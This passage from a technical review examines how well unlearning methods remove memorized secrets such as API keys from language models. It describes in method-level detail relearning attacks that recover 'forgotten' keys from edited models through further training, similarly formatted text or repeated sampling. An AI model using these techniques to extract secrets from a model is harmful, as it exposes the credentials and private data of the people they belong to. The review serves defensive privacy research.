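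In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tried the method on ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier. Its accuracy dropped from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 further training steps.

They also argue that such a certificate can't both preserve a model's quality and be much faster than retraining. The proof treats all starting weights alike, so it also applies to random ones. If the trained model reaches good accuracy after T steps, random weights must do so almost as reliably:

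P(poor result from random weights) ≤ e^ε · P(poor result from trained weights) + 2δ

But then those T steps would also train a model from scratch quickly, so retraining would not have been slow. The argument also casts doubt on the speedup that Koloskova and colleagues measured. Their method reached 40% accuracy on another image set in 10 passes, compared with 18 for retraining. At their ε of 1, random weights put through the same noisy steps should have done nearly as well, so the advantage probably did not come from what the original model had learned.

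A certificate designed for random keys might avoid this limit. Koloskova and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which caps an attacker's chance of recovering a 128-bit key at about 1 in 100,000. With ε = 40 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, their formula requires about 1/28 as much noise, and the cap falls to 1 in 10 billion. Dolgova and Stich's inequality no longer rules anything out at ε = 40 because the factor e^ε is so large. No study here tests such settings on a language model, and these settings would not usefully protect passwords.

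Dolgova and Stich's own method adds noise to one block of weights at a time. It also replaces the maximum distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. When they deleted one class of images from CIFAR-10, their method reached 83.4% accuracy in under a minute, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes. Their experiments included ResNet-18, an image classifier with roughly 11 million weights.

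The estimate is a weak point for keys because it came from just ten pairs of training runs, with and without some of the data. Even if all ten distances are below the chosen limit, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of exceeding it is under 26%. When the distance exceeds the limit, the guarantee fails, so an attacker's chance of recovering a key could in principle be far higher than δ.

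Other recent work reduces the noise by using more information about the data. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, point out that unlearning only has to hide the deleted data, while differential privacy has to hide every difference between neighboring datasets. The noise can therefore depend on how stable the result is for the particular retain set. They prove this for simpler problems, such as finding a median or fitting a support vector machine. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the example being deleted. According to Heinzler and colleagues, this may make the reference model also depend on the forget set. A developer removing a key this way would have to check that the amount of noise doesn't itself reveal something about the string.

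### Does any certificate cover a language model?

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, names DP2Unlearning as a way to get formal guarantees for language models. In this method, by Al Mahmud and colleagues, the developer trains a base model with differential privacy and saves it, then fine-tunes a copy on the same data without differential privacy. People use the fine-tuned copy. When a deletion request arrives, the developer discards that copy and fine-tunes the saved base model on the retain set alone. The deleted data has influenced the new model only through the differentially private training, so the (ε, δ) guarantee from that training still applies.

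The researchers tested this on Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion weights, and Llama 2, with seven billion. Each deletion took half as many passes over the data as retraining but gave slightly worse results. On Phi, the initial training took 91 minutes with DP-SGD and 34 without it, so the method would save time overall only after about four deletions.

Both models were already pretrained, and the guarantee covers only the 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors that the researchers added. DP-SGD also required too much compute for them to run on Llama 2, so they instead used a program that randomly replaces noun phrases in the training text with similar ones. The program might not identify a random key as a noun phrase, and would then leave it in place.

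Heinzler and colleagues note that a model trained with differential privacy already meets the definition of certified unlearning for any single deleted example, without any change to its weights. VaultGemma was pretrained this way, so its privacy guarantee also certifies unlearning of a key that appears in a single training sequence. The guarantee weakens with each additional copy of the key. No published certificate seems to cover the pretraining data of an ordinary language model, so a developer who wants a proof for a key in that data has to retrain, or replay the run if a log and a clean checkpoint exist.

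## Can a key be edited out of a trained model?

A developer who can neither retrain a model nor replay its training can still change the finished weights directly, often within minutes. In this approach, called approximate unlearning, the developer edits the model, tests whether it still produces the key, and stops when the scores look acceptable. Some methods train the whole model not to produce the key, while others search for the weights that produce it and change only those.

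### Training in reverse

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by moving each weight in the direction that makes a text less likely. The developer minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is the usual loss with its sign reversed. This sum has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The push against each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. It is weak when p is 0.999 and almost at full strength once p has fallen to 0.01, so the developer has to decide when to stop. The updates also disturb the model's predictions for other text that relies on the same weights. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), which proposes applying such methods only to selected tokens, notes that plain ascent goes too far on tokens the model was confident about.

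A common remedy is a penalty for changing the model's behavior on other text. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original model's predictions P and the edited model's predictions Q, summed over every possible next token v:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

It is zero when the two models agree exactly and increases as they diverge. Another remedy is to keep training normally on the retain set while applying gradient ascent to the forget set.

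Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*, compared plain ascent with both remedies on three code models of about seven billion weights each. They invented 500 people with details such as addresses, bank balances and passwords, and wrote code-completion prompts about them. On average, the methods cut direct leaks by more than half and preserved over 91% of the models' coding performance. But some direct leaks remained, and the edited models became more likely to reveal details that the prompt had not requested.

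*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) builds a brake into the objective. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones, which here are the texts to forget. Let r be the edited model's probability for a text divided by the original model's. Then

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting the developer chooses. Compared with gradient ascent, this multiplies the push by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the text becomes unlikely. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, describe NPO as a way to reduce the instability of gradient ascent.

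The multiplier may slow training too early for a random key. If the model originally produced a 128-bit key with near certainty and β is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.4 when the key's probability has fallen to 2⁻²⁰, 0.03 at 2⁻⁶⁰, and 0.0003 at the chance level of 2⁻¹²⁸. Training could therefore stall while the key is still far more likely than chance, although at 2⁻⁶⁰ nobody could obtain it by sampling from that prompt.

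### CodeEraser

Chu and colleagues, whose scan of public code found so many sensitive strings, also developed the method that comes closest to removing keys specifically. In *CodeEraser*, a scanner separates the secret from the rest of the file, and the training program then minimizes

loss = log p(key) − γ · log p(surrounding code) + λ · (KL on retained code − KL on the key)

The log p(key) term applies gradient ascent to the key's tokens alone. The γ term trains the model as usual on the surrounding code, with a placeholder in place of the key. The λ term keeps the edited model close to the original on a retain set and pushes it away from the original on the key. Chu and colleagues set γ to 0.5 and λ to 0.1, and alternated between passes over the forget set and the retain set.

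Each forget set contained 32 code samples, chosen at random from those the model had memorized almost perfectly. As in the scan, the secrets included email and IP addresses as well as keys, and the researchers measured *token recall*, the share of tokens for which the model's top choice was right. For *ten-token overlap*, they let the model continue the text from each position, and counted how many ten-token runs in its output also occurred in the original. They tested coding ability with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and pass@1 is the share a model solves on its first attempt. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

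| | Token recall | Ten-token overlap | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.26% | 75.15% | 61.07% |
| Pass mark for forgetting | 40.99% | 8.82% | None |
| Gradient ascent | 24.15% | 8.24% | 40.67% |
| Ascent with a KL penalty | 16.63% | 5.48% | 48.54% |
| CodeEraser | 8.49% | 3.68% | 61.65% |

All three methods met the pass mark, but plain ascent lowered the model's coding score by a third. CodeEraser caused no measurable loss. The score rose by 0.58 points, which is less than one problem on the 164-problem test. The edit took about 25 minutes, or 47 seconds per sample, and used roughly 200 gigabytes of memory across four graphics processors.

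CodeEraser also preserved coding ability better than the other two methods on four smaller models, but it didn't always make them forget more. On CodeGen-350M, it reduced token recall from 99.25% to 45.13%, just under that model's pass mark of 48.79%, while plain ascent reduced it to 25.53%. Chu and colleagues argue that recall only has to fall to the pass mark, because further forgetting can harm the model, so their conclusion depends on whether the pass mark is low enough.

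### What the pass mark measures

Chu and colleagues set the pass mark, like the threshold in their scan, at the model's average score on unseen code. For Qwen, that code came from HumanEval and a similar set of problems.

A random key is much less predictable than ordinary code. If a 128-bit key is 30 tokens long, each token holds about 4.3 bits, and a model that has never seen the key should guess about 5% of the tokens correctly, or one or two of the 30. A model at the pass mark would get 12. CodeEraser's 8.49% on Qwen is encouraging because it is far below the pass mark and not far above 5%, but it combines keys with email addresses, whose endings are easy to guess. Chu and colleagues also tested 32 samples containing only keys, but they reported the effect on coding ability and not how much the model forgot.

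Averaging is a more serious problem for the owner of a particular key. Chu and colleagues judged each group of 32 samples by its mean scores. With a pass mark of 40.99% for token recall, 13 samples could remain intact if the model got every token of the other 19 wrong. The mark for ten-token overlap is stricter but would still allow two intact.

The 3.68% overlap that CodeEraser achieved could include a surviving key. It is also too high to come from scattered lucky guesses, because a model that gets 8.49% of tokens right independently would get ten in a row right about twice in 100 billion attempts. Some text in the forget sets must still have come out in long runs. That text may have been a repetitive string rather than a key, but the averages don't show which it was.

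Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) examined the individual scores behind such an average in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*. They applied gradient ascent to 32 memorized passages of 200 tokens until the mean recall of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, was no higher than the 33% it scored on unseen text. Five of the passages still scored above 60%, and eight had fallen below 10%. Their own version of ascent sets a limit for each passage, rechecks all the scores after every pass over the data, and continues only with the passages above the limit. A developer removing keys would need at least this check on each passage, and should report the worst score instead of the mean.

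Token recall counts only the model's top choice. If the correct token were always the second choice, with a probability of 40%, recall would be zero. But someone sampling from the model would obtain a 30-token key with probability 0.4³⁰, or about one in a trillion, on each attempt. That is still difficult, but each attempt is about 2⁸⁸ times more likely to succeed than a guess at a random 128-bit key.

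### What a chance-level test would require

None of these studies compared an edited model's score for a key with the score expected by chance, but the calculation is simple. The tester uses the model's token probabilities to calculate p, the probability of the key given its original context.

For unseen 128-bit keys, the average of p is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, which also limits how often p can be much higher. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an unseen key receives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁸ or more is at most

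2⁻¹²⁸ / 2⁻¹⁰⁸ = 2⁻²⁰

or about one in a million. So 2⁻¹⁰⁸ would be a reasonable pass mark. It applies to each key separately, doesn't depend on how predictable ordinary code is, and requires no retrained model for comparison.

The test also needs a lower limit, because gradient ascent can make a key less likely than a random one. The tester can score 10,000 random keys of the same format in the same place and rank the true key among them. If the model retains nothing about the true key, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

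| Result for the true key | What it means |
|---|---|
| p = 2⁻¹⁰ | Sampling produces the key about once in 1,000 tries |
| p = 2⁻⁶⁰ | Too unlikely to sample, but the model almost certainly retains a trace |
| p near 2⁻¹²⁸, in the middle of the random keys | No sign that the model has seen the key |
| p = 2⁻²⁰⁰, below all the random keys | The edit went too far, and the key now stands out for being unlikely |

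Bărbulescu and Triantafillou also count passages with very low scores as failures, because an attacker may be able to recognize text that the model is unusually unlikely to produce.

### Editing particular weights

If a small set of weights produced a memorized string, a developer could remove those weights and leave the rest alone. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith et al., 2024) compares 17 ways of reducing memorization, several of which try to do this. The most successful, *BalancedSubnet*, learns to identify a small set of weights that the model needs to reproduce the memorized strings, with a penalty for choosing weights that it also needs for other text. It then sets the chosen weights to zero.

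They used two Pythia models with known memorized passages, and measured the share the models completed exactly by greedy decoding. They also measured perplexity on other text, where lower is better:

| | Passages reproduced, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 53.47% → 9.11% | 21.98 → 23.02 | 89 seconds |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.31% → 6.53% | 19.46 → 22.73 | 233 seconds |

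In the larger model, one passage in 15 remained and perplexity rose by 17%. A competing method that removes weights one after another left only 1.39% of the passages but took ten hours and raised perplexity to 34.57.

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) edits neurons, each defined as one column of weights in a layer. The method can calculate how strongly each neuron promotes every token in the vocabulary. Given a prompt and a token to suppress, it selects layers in which that token ranks high, then picks neurons in those layers that are active on the prompt and closely associated with the token. It lowers the token's score in each neuron, converts the scores back into weights, and repeats this until the token's rank has fallen far enough.

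REVS does this only for the two rarest tokens of each secret. Ashuach and colleagues tested it on email addresses and web addresses that Llama 3 8B had memorized in pretraining, and on invented social security numbers that they had taught the model. They removed some of the secrets and checked whether the model could still reproduce the others:

| | Forgetting score, REVS | Other secrets kept, REVS | Forgetting score, NPO with KL | Other secrets kept, NPO with KL |
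|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 98.9% | 82.2% | 38.8% | 6.3% |
| Email addresses | 59.7% | 65.7% | 24.3% | 51.0% |
| Web addresses | 78.2% | 30.9% | 11.0% | 50.9% |

The numbers are the closest match to random keys, and REVS did best on them. But a perfect forgetting score is easy to get, because it only requires that at least one of the secret's two target tokens fall outside the model's 99 most likely choices. That token can still have a probability of up to 1%, so the model could still produce the secret once in 100 tries.

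The real probability may be much lower, but the untouched tokens are also a problem. If each token of a 30-token key holds 4.3 bits, the two suppressed tokens account for fewer than nine bits. Someone who obtained the other 28 tokens would have about 370 combinations to try. REVS could target every token, but that might damage the model more. Even when it targeted only two tokens per number, the model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems fell from 47.8% to 44.2%.

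Boutet and Magnana's method, Sani, resets a random half of the neurons in the last layer before retraining, without looking for the ones responsible for memorization. When they applied it to BERT, the number of times the model produced one of 380 listed terms fell from 470,000 to 60,000 after one pass over the data, and to 30,000 after two. Almost all the improvement came from terms that were frequent in the training data. The model produced very rare terms slightly more often than before, which suggests the method may work poorly on keys, since many occur only a few times.

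### Changing only a few tokens

*Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a method for copyrighted text that changes the model's predictions at only some of the tokens. In the main experiments, the program skips five tokens, targets the next one, and repeats this to the end of the text. At each target, it takes the model's ten most likely tokens, deletes the correct one, rescales the remaining nine probabilities to add up to one, and trains the model toward the resulting distribution. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions steady at all other positions.

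In a first test on four models trained to recite ten articles of about 380 words each, Obliviate reduced the longest match between a model's output and the original from more than 360 words to four or five. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by at most about two points.

Like the Goldfish loss, Obliviate protects a book better than a key, because someone who knows the key's format can try every possible token at the altered positions. In a 30-token key, it would target five tokens, which have about 2.6 million possible combinations (about 21 bits). The KL penalty would keep the other 25 tokens close to their memorized probabilities. Obliviate also skips any token with a probability of 100%, because there is then no sensible replacement. A strongly memorized key may consist largely of such tokens. Russinovich and Salem intended the method for ordinary use and acknowledge that a determined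 attacker could still extract information.

### Is a memorized string stored in one place?

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarizes several studies that disagree about how far memorization can be localized. Huang, Yang and Potts found that a memorized paragraph depends on many triggers in the preceding text, and that the model fills the gaps with its general language ability. Stoehr and colleagues traced memorized passages to the lower layers, particularly one component there. Menta and colleagues reduced memorization by switching off parts of the highest layers.

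*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that separate neurons handle memorization and generalization. Its experiments cover only a GPT-2 model trained from scratch and a fine-tuned Llama 3.2. In contrast, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that models trained on reasoning problems, some of which had wrong answers, memorized those answers by building on the computations they used for the correct ones. Removing the memorized answers could therefore damage the reasoning.

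An edit can stop a model from reproducing a key without removing all of the key from the weights. The model has to get every token right to reproduce a long string, so a disruption at any point can end the match. When Russinovich and Salem targeted only about 2% of an article's tokens, the longest match shrank by more than 80%. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that removing individual weights worked better on the Pythia models than removing whole neurons, which suggests that memorized strings don't correspond neatly to neurons.

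Researchers have better evidence about where in a text memorization shows. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities from a model trained on certain text with those from a model trained on less of it. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, a tenth of the token positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the first model's advantage in predicting the text. In a sentence that gives someone's phone number, for example, both models can predict the word "is", but only the model trained on the sentence can predict the digits. This supports applying ascent only to the key's tokens, as CodeEraser does, but it doesn't identify the weights involved.

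Zhang and colleagues use these positions to correct a model's internal state as it generates text, without changing any weights. *UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for whole pieces of code. Before the correction, repeated attempts extracted at least 50 consecutive tokens from 188 to 262 of 300 target programs, depending on the model and dataset. After it, they extracted that much from zero to two. However, a test for runs of 50 tokens would miss most keys, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the correction.

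Random keys may be easier to separate from the rest of a model than paragraphs are, because no other text depends on their characters. In one of Sakarvadia and colleagues' experiments, BalancedSubnet stopped a small language model from exactly reproducing the randomly altered passages it had memorized, and perplexity rose only from 56.87 to 57.18. When Chu and colleagues removed samples containing only keys from CodeParrot, its coding scores improved slightly, but this may be noise because the model solves only about 4% of the problems on its first attempt.

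### Removing many keys, or many copies of one

Chu and colleagues also removed between 8 and 512 samples from CodeParrot at once. Its coding ability changed little with up to 128 samples but dropped noticeably with 256 and 512. They leave larger requests, such as 10,000 samples, to future work. The combined score for forgetting and retention in REVS also fell as the number of targeted email and web addresses grew, but it remained stable for social security numbers.

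In both studies, the researchers removed all the secrets in a single operation. A company that receives a complaint every week would have to edit a model it had already edited many times. Neither study tested whether the damage could accumulate over repeated edits, or whether a later edit could bring back a key that an earlier one had suppressed.

A key pasted into many files may survive an edit, because CodeEraser lowers the key's probability after the code in one file, and the same key may follow quite different code elsewhere. REVS provides some evidence of this problem. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the removal of social security numbers with prompts that they had not used for the edit, the forgetting score was 89.7%, down from 98.9% with the original prompts. The score for NPO with a KL penalty fell less, from 38.8% to 36.1%, but it was much lower to begin with. A developer should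 therefore leave some of the key's known contexts out of the edit and use them to test it.

### Why none of these methods gives a guarantee

Unlike certified unlearning, these methods add no noise to hide what remains of the key. They change the weights until a test score is low enough, but do not limit how far the result can be from a model retrained without the key. Russinovich and Salem say that approximate methods trade theoretical guarantees for efficiency.

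Test scores can't guarantee that a key has been removed, because they cover only the prompts that someone tried. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁹ possible prompts of 50 tokens. An attacker who has the weights can also use methods other than prompting, for example training the model further.

Most of these edits also use the key itself. Gradient ascent computes the new weights from the old weights and the key, so the new weights could contain information about the key even if the old ones did not. For example, the key could end up less likely than every random alternative, which would distinguish it from them.

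An edit that never uses the key can't add information about it to the weights. A developer can make such an edit by training only on other text, or on the same code with a fixed placeholder in place of the key. When Sakarvadia and colleagues trained a small language model further on unaffected data, it stopped reproducing any of the randomly altered passages, but this took about 40 times as long as BalancedSubnet. There is no proof of how much existing information about a key such training removes.

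## Can a removed key be recovered?

A model that no longer outputs a key may still contain it. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten content by training a model further, by comparing it with an older version, and by sending it the same prompt thousands of times. The first two methods require the model's weights, but anyone who can send prompts can use the third.

### What counts as evidence

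If an edited model can reproduce a key after being trained on it, that doesn't show the key was still in the weights, because any model can learn a key from a copy of it. Some studies instead measure how quickly the model relearns the removed text, and take fast relearning as a sign that the text was still there. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that this test has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how fast a model that had really lost the text would learn it. A developer can also make a model slower to train without removing anything.

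One recovery test uses a group of independent secrets. Suppose a developer removes 100 random keys from a model. A tester trains the edited model on 80 of them and checks whether it then produces any of the other 20. The 80 keys contain no information about the 20, so if the model produces one of the 20, the information must still have been in the weights. The edit may only have trained the model not to produce such strings in general, and training on the 80 keys undoes that.

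The tester can also train on any other text that doesn't contain or depend on the key, such as a set of news articles. This training can't add information about a random 128-bit key, so if the tester recovers the key even once, the weights almost certainly still held information about it before the training.

Deeb and Roger define complete removal as independence from the secret:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

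Here θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, and Y is the secret. I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. It is zero only when the two are independent.

Testing whether removed facts can be recovered requires a control, because a model can guess some facts. The ideal control is a retrained reference model that goes through the same further training. If the reference model also starts giving the right answers, it either guessed them or learned them from the new text. The chance of guessing a random key is known in advance, but the control would still reveal an overlooked copy of the key in the tester's text.

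A failed recovery is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Deeb and Roger point out that an edit could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some facts wouldn't uncover the rest.

### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger removed four sets of facts from Llama 3 8B. The model had learned three of them in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions on hazardous topics. The fourth set paired random names with random birth years, which the researchers taught the model by fine-tuning.

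They divided each set into five groups of 157 facts. After unlearning all five, they trained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth with four-option questions. They tried three unlearning methods:

- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
- RMU (*representation misdirection for unlearning*) disturbs the model's internal state when it reads text from the forget set.
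- The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%, and measured the outcome as

recovery rate = (edited model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

| Method | Three sets of pretrained facts | Random birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | At least 88% | Under 35% |
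| Training on wrong answers | At least 88% | Under 35% |
| RMU | At least 88% | Still high |

A recovery rate of 88% slightly overstates how much was recovered, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70% and the edited one 61.6% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the edited model would still have regained 81% of the accuracy above chance. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery either. When the researchers applied RMU to the historical years so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the years.

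### Random birthdays

The birthdays resemble keys more than the other facts do, because no pattern helps anyone guess them. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on four of the groups. Its best score on the fifth was 31.2%, so learning the birthdays in some groups helps little in guessing those in the others.

For two of the three methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, recovery was not far above chance. These methods may therefore have removed most of the birthdays from the weights, or left them in a form that this kind of training couldn't recover.

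The result was sensitive to a small mistake in the data. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the "forgotten" answers. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the finding reversed for these two methods. They do not explain why so few duplicates mattered.

The corrected result offers a developer limited reassurance, because the model had learned the birthdays in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that such changes are superficial and easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look more robust than it is. A key from public code usually enters the model in pretraining, and all three methods failed on information learned at that stage. The same warning applies to REVS, the neuron-editing method, whose best result was on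 invented social security numbers that researchers had taught the model.

The birthdays are also far simpler than keys. Choosing among four years takes two bits of information, and the model only had to recognize the right year rather than write out a long string.

In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger made sure the birthdays stayed in the model by teaching them to the first half of the layers and applying unlearning only to the second half. They also required the model to keep some birthdays while forgetting others, so it couldn't refuse every question about birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten ones fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts even when an edit hides only selected ones.

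### Recovery from harmless text

An attacker may not have any of the removed data. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether loosely related public text would be enough to recover it in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel until it had memorized the text, and used several methods to remove it. They then trained the edited model on general facts about the characters, written by another model and containing no text from the excerpt.

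When given the first half of fifteen 80-word passages, the retrained model reproduced much more of the second half than the edited model had, some of it word for word. Unlike the multiple-choice tests, this experiment tested for verbatim text, although ordinary prose is easier to guess than a key.

A smaller experiment shows the effect of repetition. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on long lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times. They applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair, then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The table gives the share of 100 test prompts for which the pair came back:

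| Length of retraining | 1 copy of the pair | 3 copies | 5 copies | 7 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The single-copy column works as a control for the possibility that the model might have guessed "Mark", a common name, since the same kind of training never produced the pair there. For keys, the experiment suggests that the text before a string can help recover the string, and that every extra copy in the original data makes this easier. It doesn't show that a single copy of a key is safe, because 17 steps is very little training.

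Recovery also depended on how far the unlearning had gone. In a test with invented authors, Hu and colleagues retrained the model on text that left out certain book titles. They recovered those titles more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning. The success rate fell when retraining went beyond 40 steps, so a tester who tries only one amount of retraining may miss a recoverable string.

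After unlearning with RMU, the model easily relearned the answers to multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get it to complete sentences. So high scores on multiple-choice tests don't prove that an attacker could extract a key character by character.

### Similar form matters more than similar subject

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that when further training revives a model's removed memories, the form of the training sentences matters more than their subject. In an earlier benchmark, text related to the removed material worked best, but the datasets differed in size, so the models trained on related text also received more weight updates. With an equal number of updates, most of the difference disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

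They then compared subject and form directly. Llama 2 had learned about 200 invented authors, and they used three methods to make it forget ten of them. One retraining set asked other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test questions. The researchers measured similarity of form as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

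where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same wording and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

Retraining on the set with the same wording consistently recovered more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, retraining on questions about the forgotten authors recovered no names, however long it lasted, while retraining on questions with the same wording recovered some after a few updates. A name counted only if the model produced it in full. Since the names were invented and often unusual, exact matches are good evidence that the weights still contained them.

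Fine-tuning seems more likely to revive a removed key than other removed text, because all the keys from one provider share a format and programmers often assign them in nearly identical lines of code. A company that fine-tunes an edited model on its own software would train it on many such lines and might revive a key unintentionally. Yoon, Hong and colleagues did not test this.

One proposed defense is to rewrite the forget set in many forms before unlearning. This reportedly suppresses recovery, speeds up forgetting and does less damage to the model's other abilities. A developer can't paraphrase a key, but they could vary the code around it.

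### Which parts of an edit come undone

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, examined the internals of models before unlearning, after it, and after retraining. They classify unlearning by whether it damages the model's other abilities and whether retraining can reverse it. They found it extremely hard to make forgetting irreversible without damaging other abilities, but report one case that seemed to achieve this.

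In one experiment, researchers tried to remove paper abstracts and GitHub code from a model with six billion weights. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered accuracy on that text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of retraining on the same text raised accuracy to about 77%, but the model may simply have learned the text again. Stronger evidence that the information remained is that the model's internal representations had barely changed after unlearning. Small changes near a model's output can greatly lower its test scores while leaving most of its internal processing intact.

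When Xu and colleagues processed a long series of removal requests, some models lost nearly all their abilities and then regained them after brief retraining. Retraining on the forget set (the text to be removed) restored models fastest, while retraining on other text from the same field or on unrelated text took longer. Even a model that produces nonsense after an edit may therefore still contain the removed text.

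Xiao, Xu and colleagues offer an explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Across many tokens, the points spread out widely in a few directions, the *dominant components*, and only slightly in the others, the *minor components*. The dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, while the minor ones contain more of what is specific to each text.

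Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Their simplified mathematical model predicts that after t steps, retraining has reversed a share of about

1 − exp(−c · σ² · t)

of the change in a given direction, where σ² is the spread of the points in that direction and c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it will have reversed only about 2.3% in a direction with a hundredth of the spread.

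This could explain why sentences of similar form are so effective. An edit that mainly changes what all keys have in common would stop the model from writing keys in general but leave the characters of a particular key in place. Other text in the same form would then undo the edit. None of these studies measured where a random key lies among the components.

### Defenses against further training

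Xiao and colleagues' own method, *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), removes the dominant components from the unlearning objective so that the edit has to change the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure. These are the results for the years of historical events, on which the original model scored 68.4%:

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
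|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% |

CIR is an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the weight updates. MLP Breaking is another way of disrupting internal states. Most of the improvement over plain RMU came from CIR. Adding MCU lowered the final score by another 3.7 points, which could be chance if the test had about 157 questions, as Deeb and Roger's did. But Xiao and colleagues also found improvements on two other sets of questions.

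Accuracy in the last row is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge, scoring 63.8 instead of 65.1 on a broad exam. This is much better than the methods Deeb and Roger tested. However, the test covers multiple-choice facts, and the mathematical argument assumes a limited amount of retraining on text similar to the forget set, whereas an attacker could retrain for longer or on different text.

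Earlier defenses that try to make fine-tuning difficult have done worse. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to the internal representations of harmful material. They tried many learning rates and lengths of training, as anyone who fine-tunes models routinely does, and restored accuracy to the level they got by training the original model.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes a method that trains the model to be uncertain about each token of the forget set, and stops training on a token once the uncertainty is high enough. The edited model resisted rephrased questions and prompts designed to get around the edit, and it scored 0.000 for verbatim memorization on passages from Harry Potter books. But retraining on the forget set weakened the effect, a vulnerability the paper acknowledges. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model may have partly learned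 the text again.

BLADE's score of zero is below the 0.145 scored by a model retrained without the books, which could presumably guess some of the text. BLADE therefore made the passages less likely than they would be for a model that had never seen them. Removing a key this way could leave a recognizable trace.

### Repeated sampling

Some forms of recovery don't require training. Most unlearning studies test models with greedy decoding, which gives the same answer each time. Real services usually sample at random, so a user who repeats a prompt gets different answers. *Leak@k* (2025) concludes that current unlearning methods do not make models forget under this kind of sampling.

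The paper criticizes an earlier evaluation for averaging leakage over individual answers instead of measuring the chance that at least one answer in a series leaks. If an edited model produces a key in 1% of its answers, it looks 99% clean on average, but the chance of at least one leak is 63% after 100 tries and 99.3% after 500.

*Leak@k* also gives an example in which sampling an unlikely first sensitive token made the model assign much higher probabilities to the sensitive tokens that followed. Similarly, even without unlearning, the first few tokens of a memorized key are the hardest to predict. An edit that suppresses only the start of a key may therefore stop protecting it once somebody samples that start.

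One proposed remedy trains the model to give less varied answers. But according to the paper, a good method should preserve variety while making sure the model never samples the sensitive tokens.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

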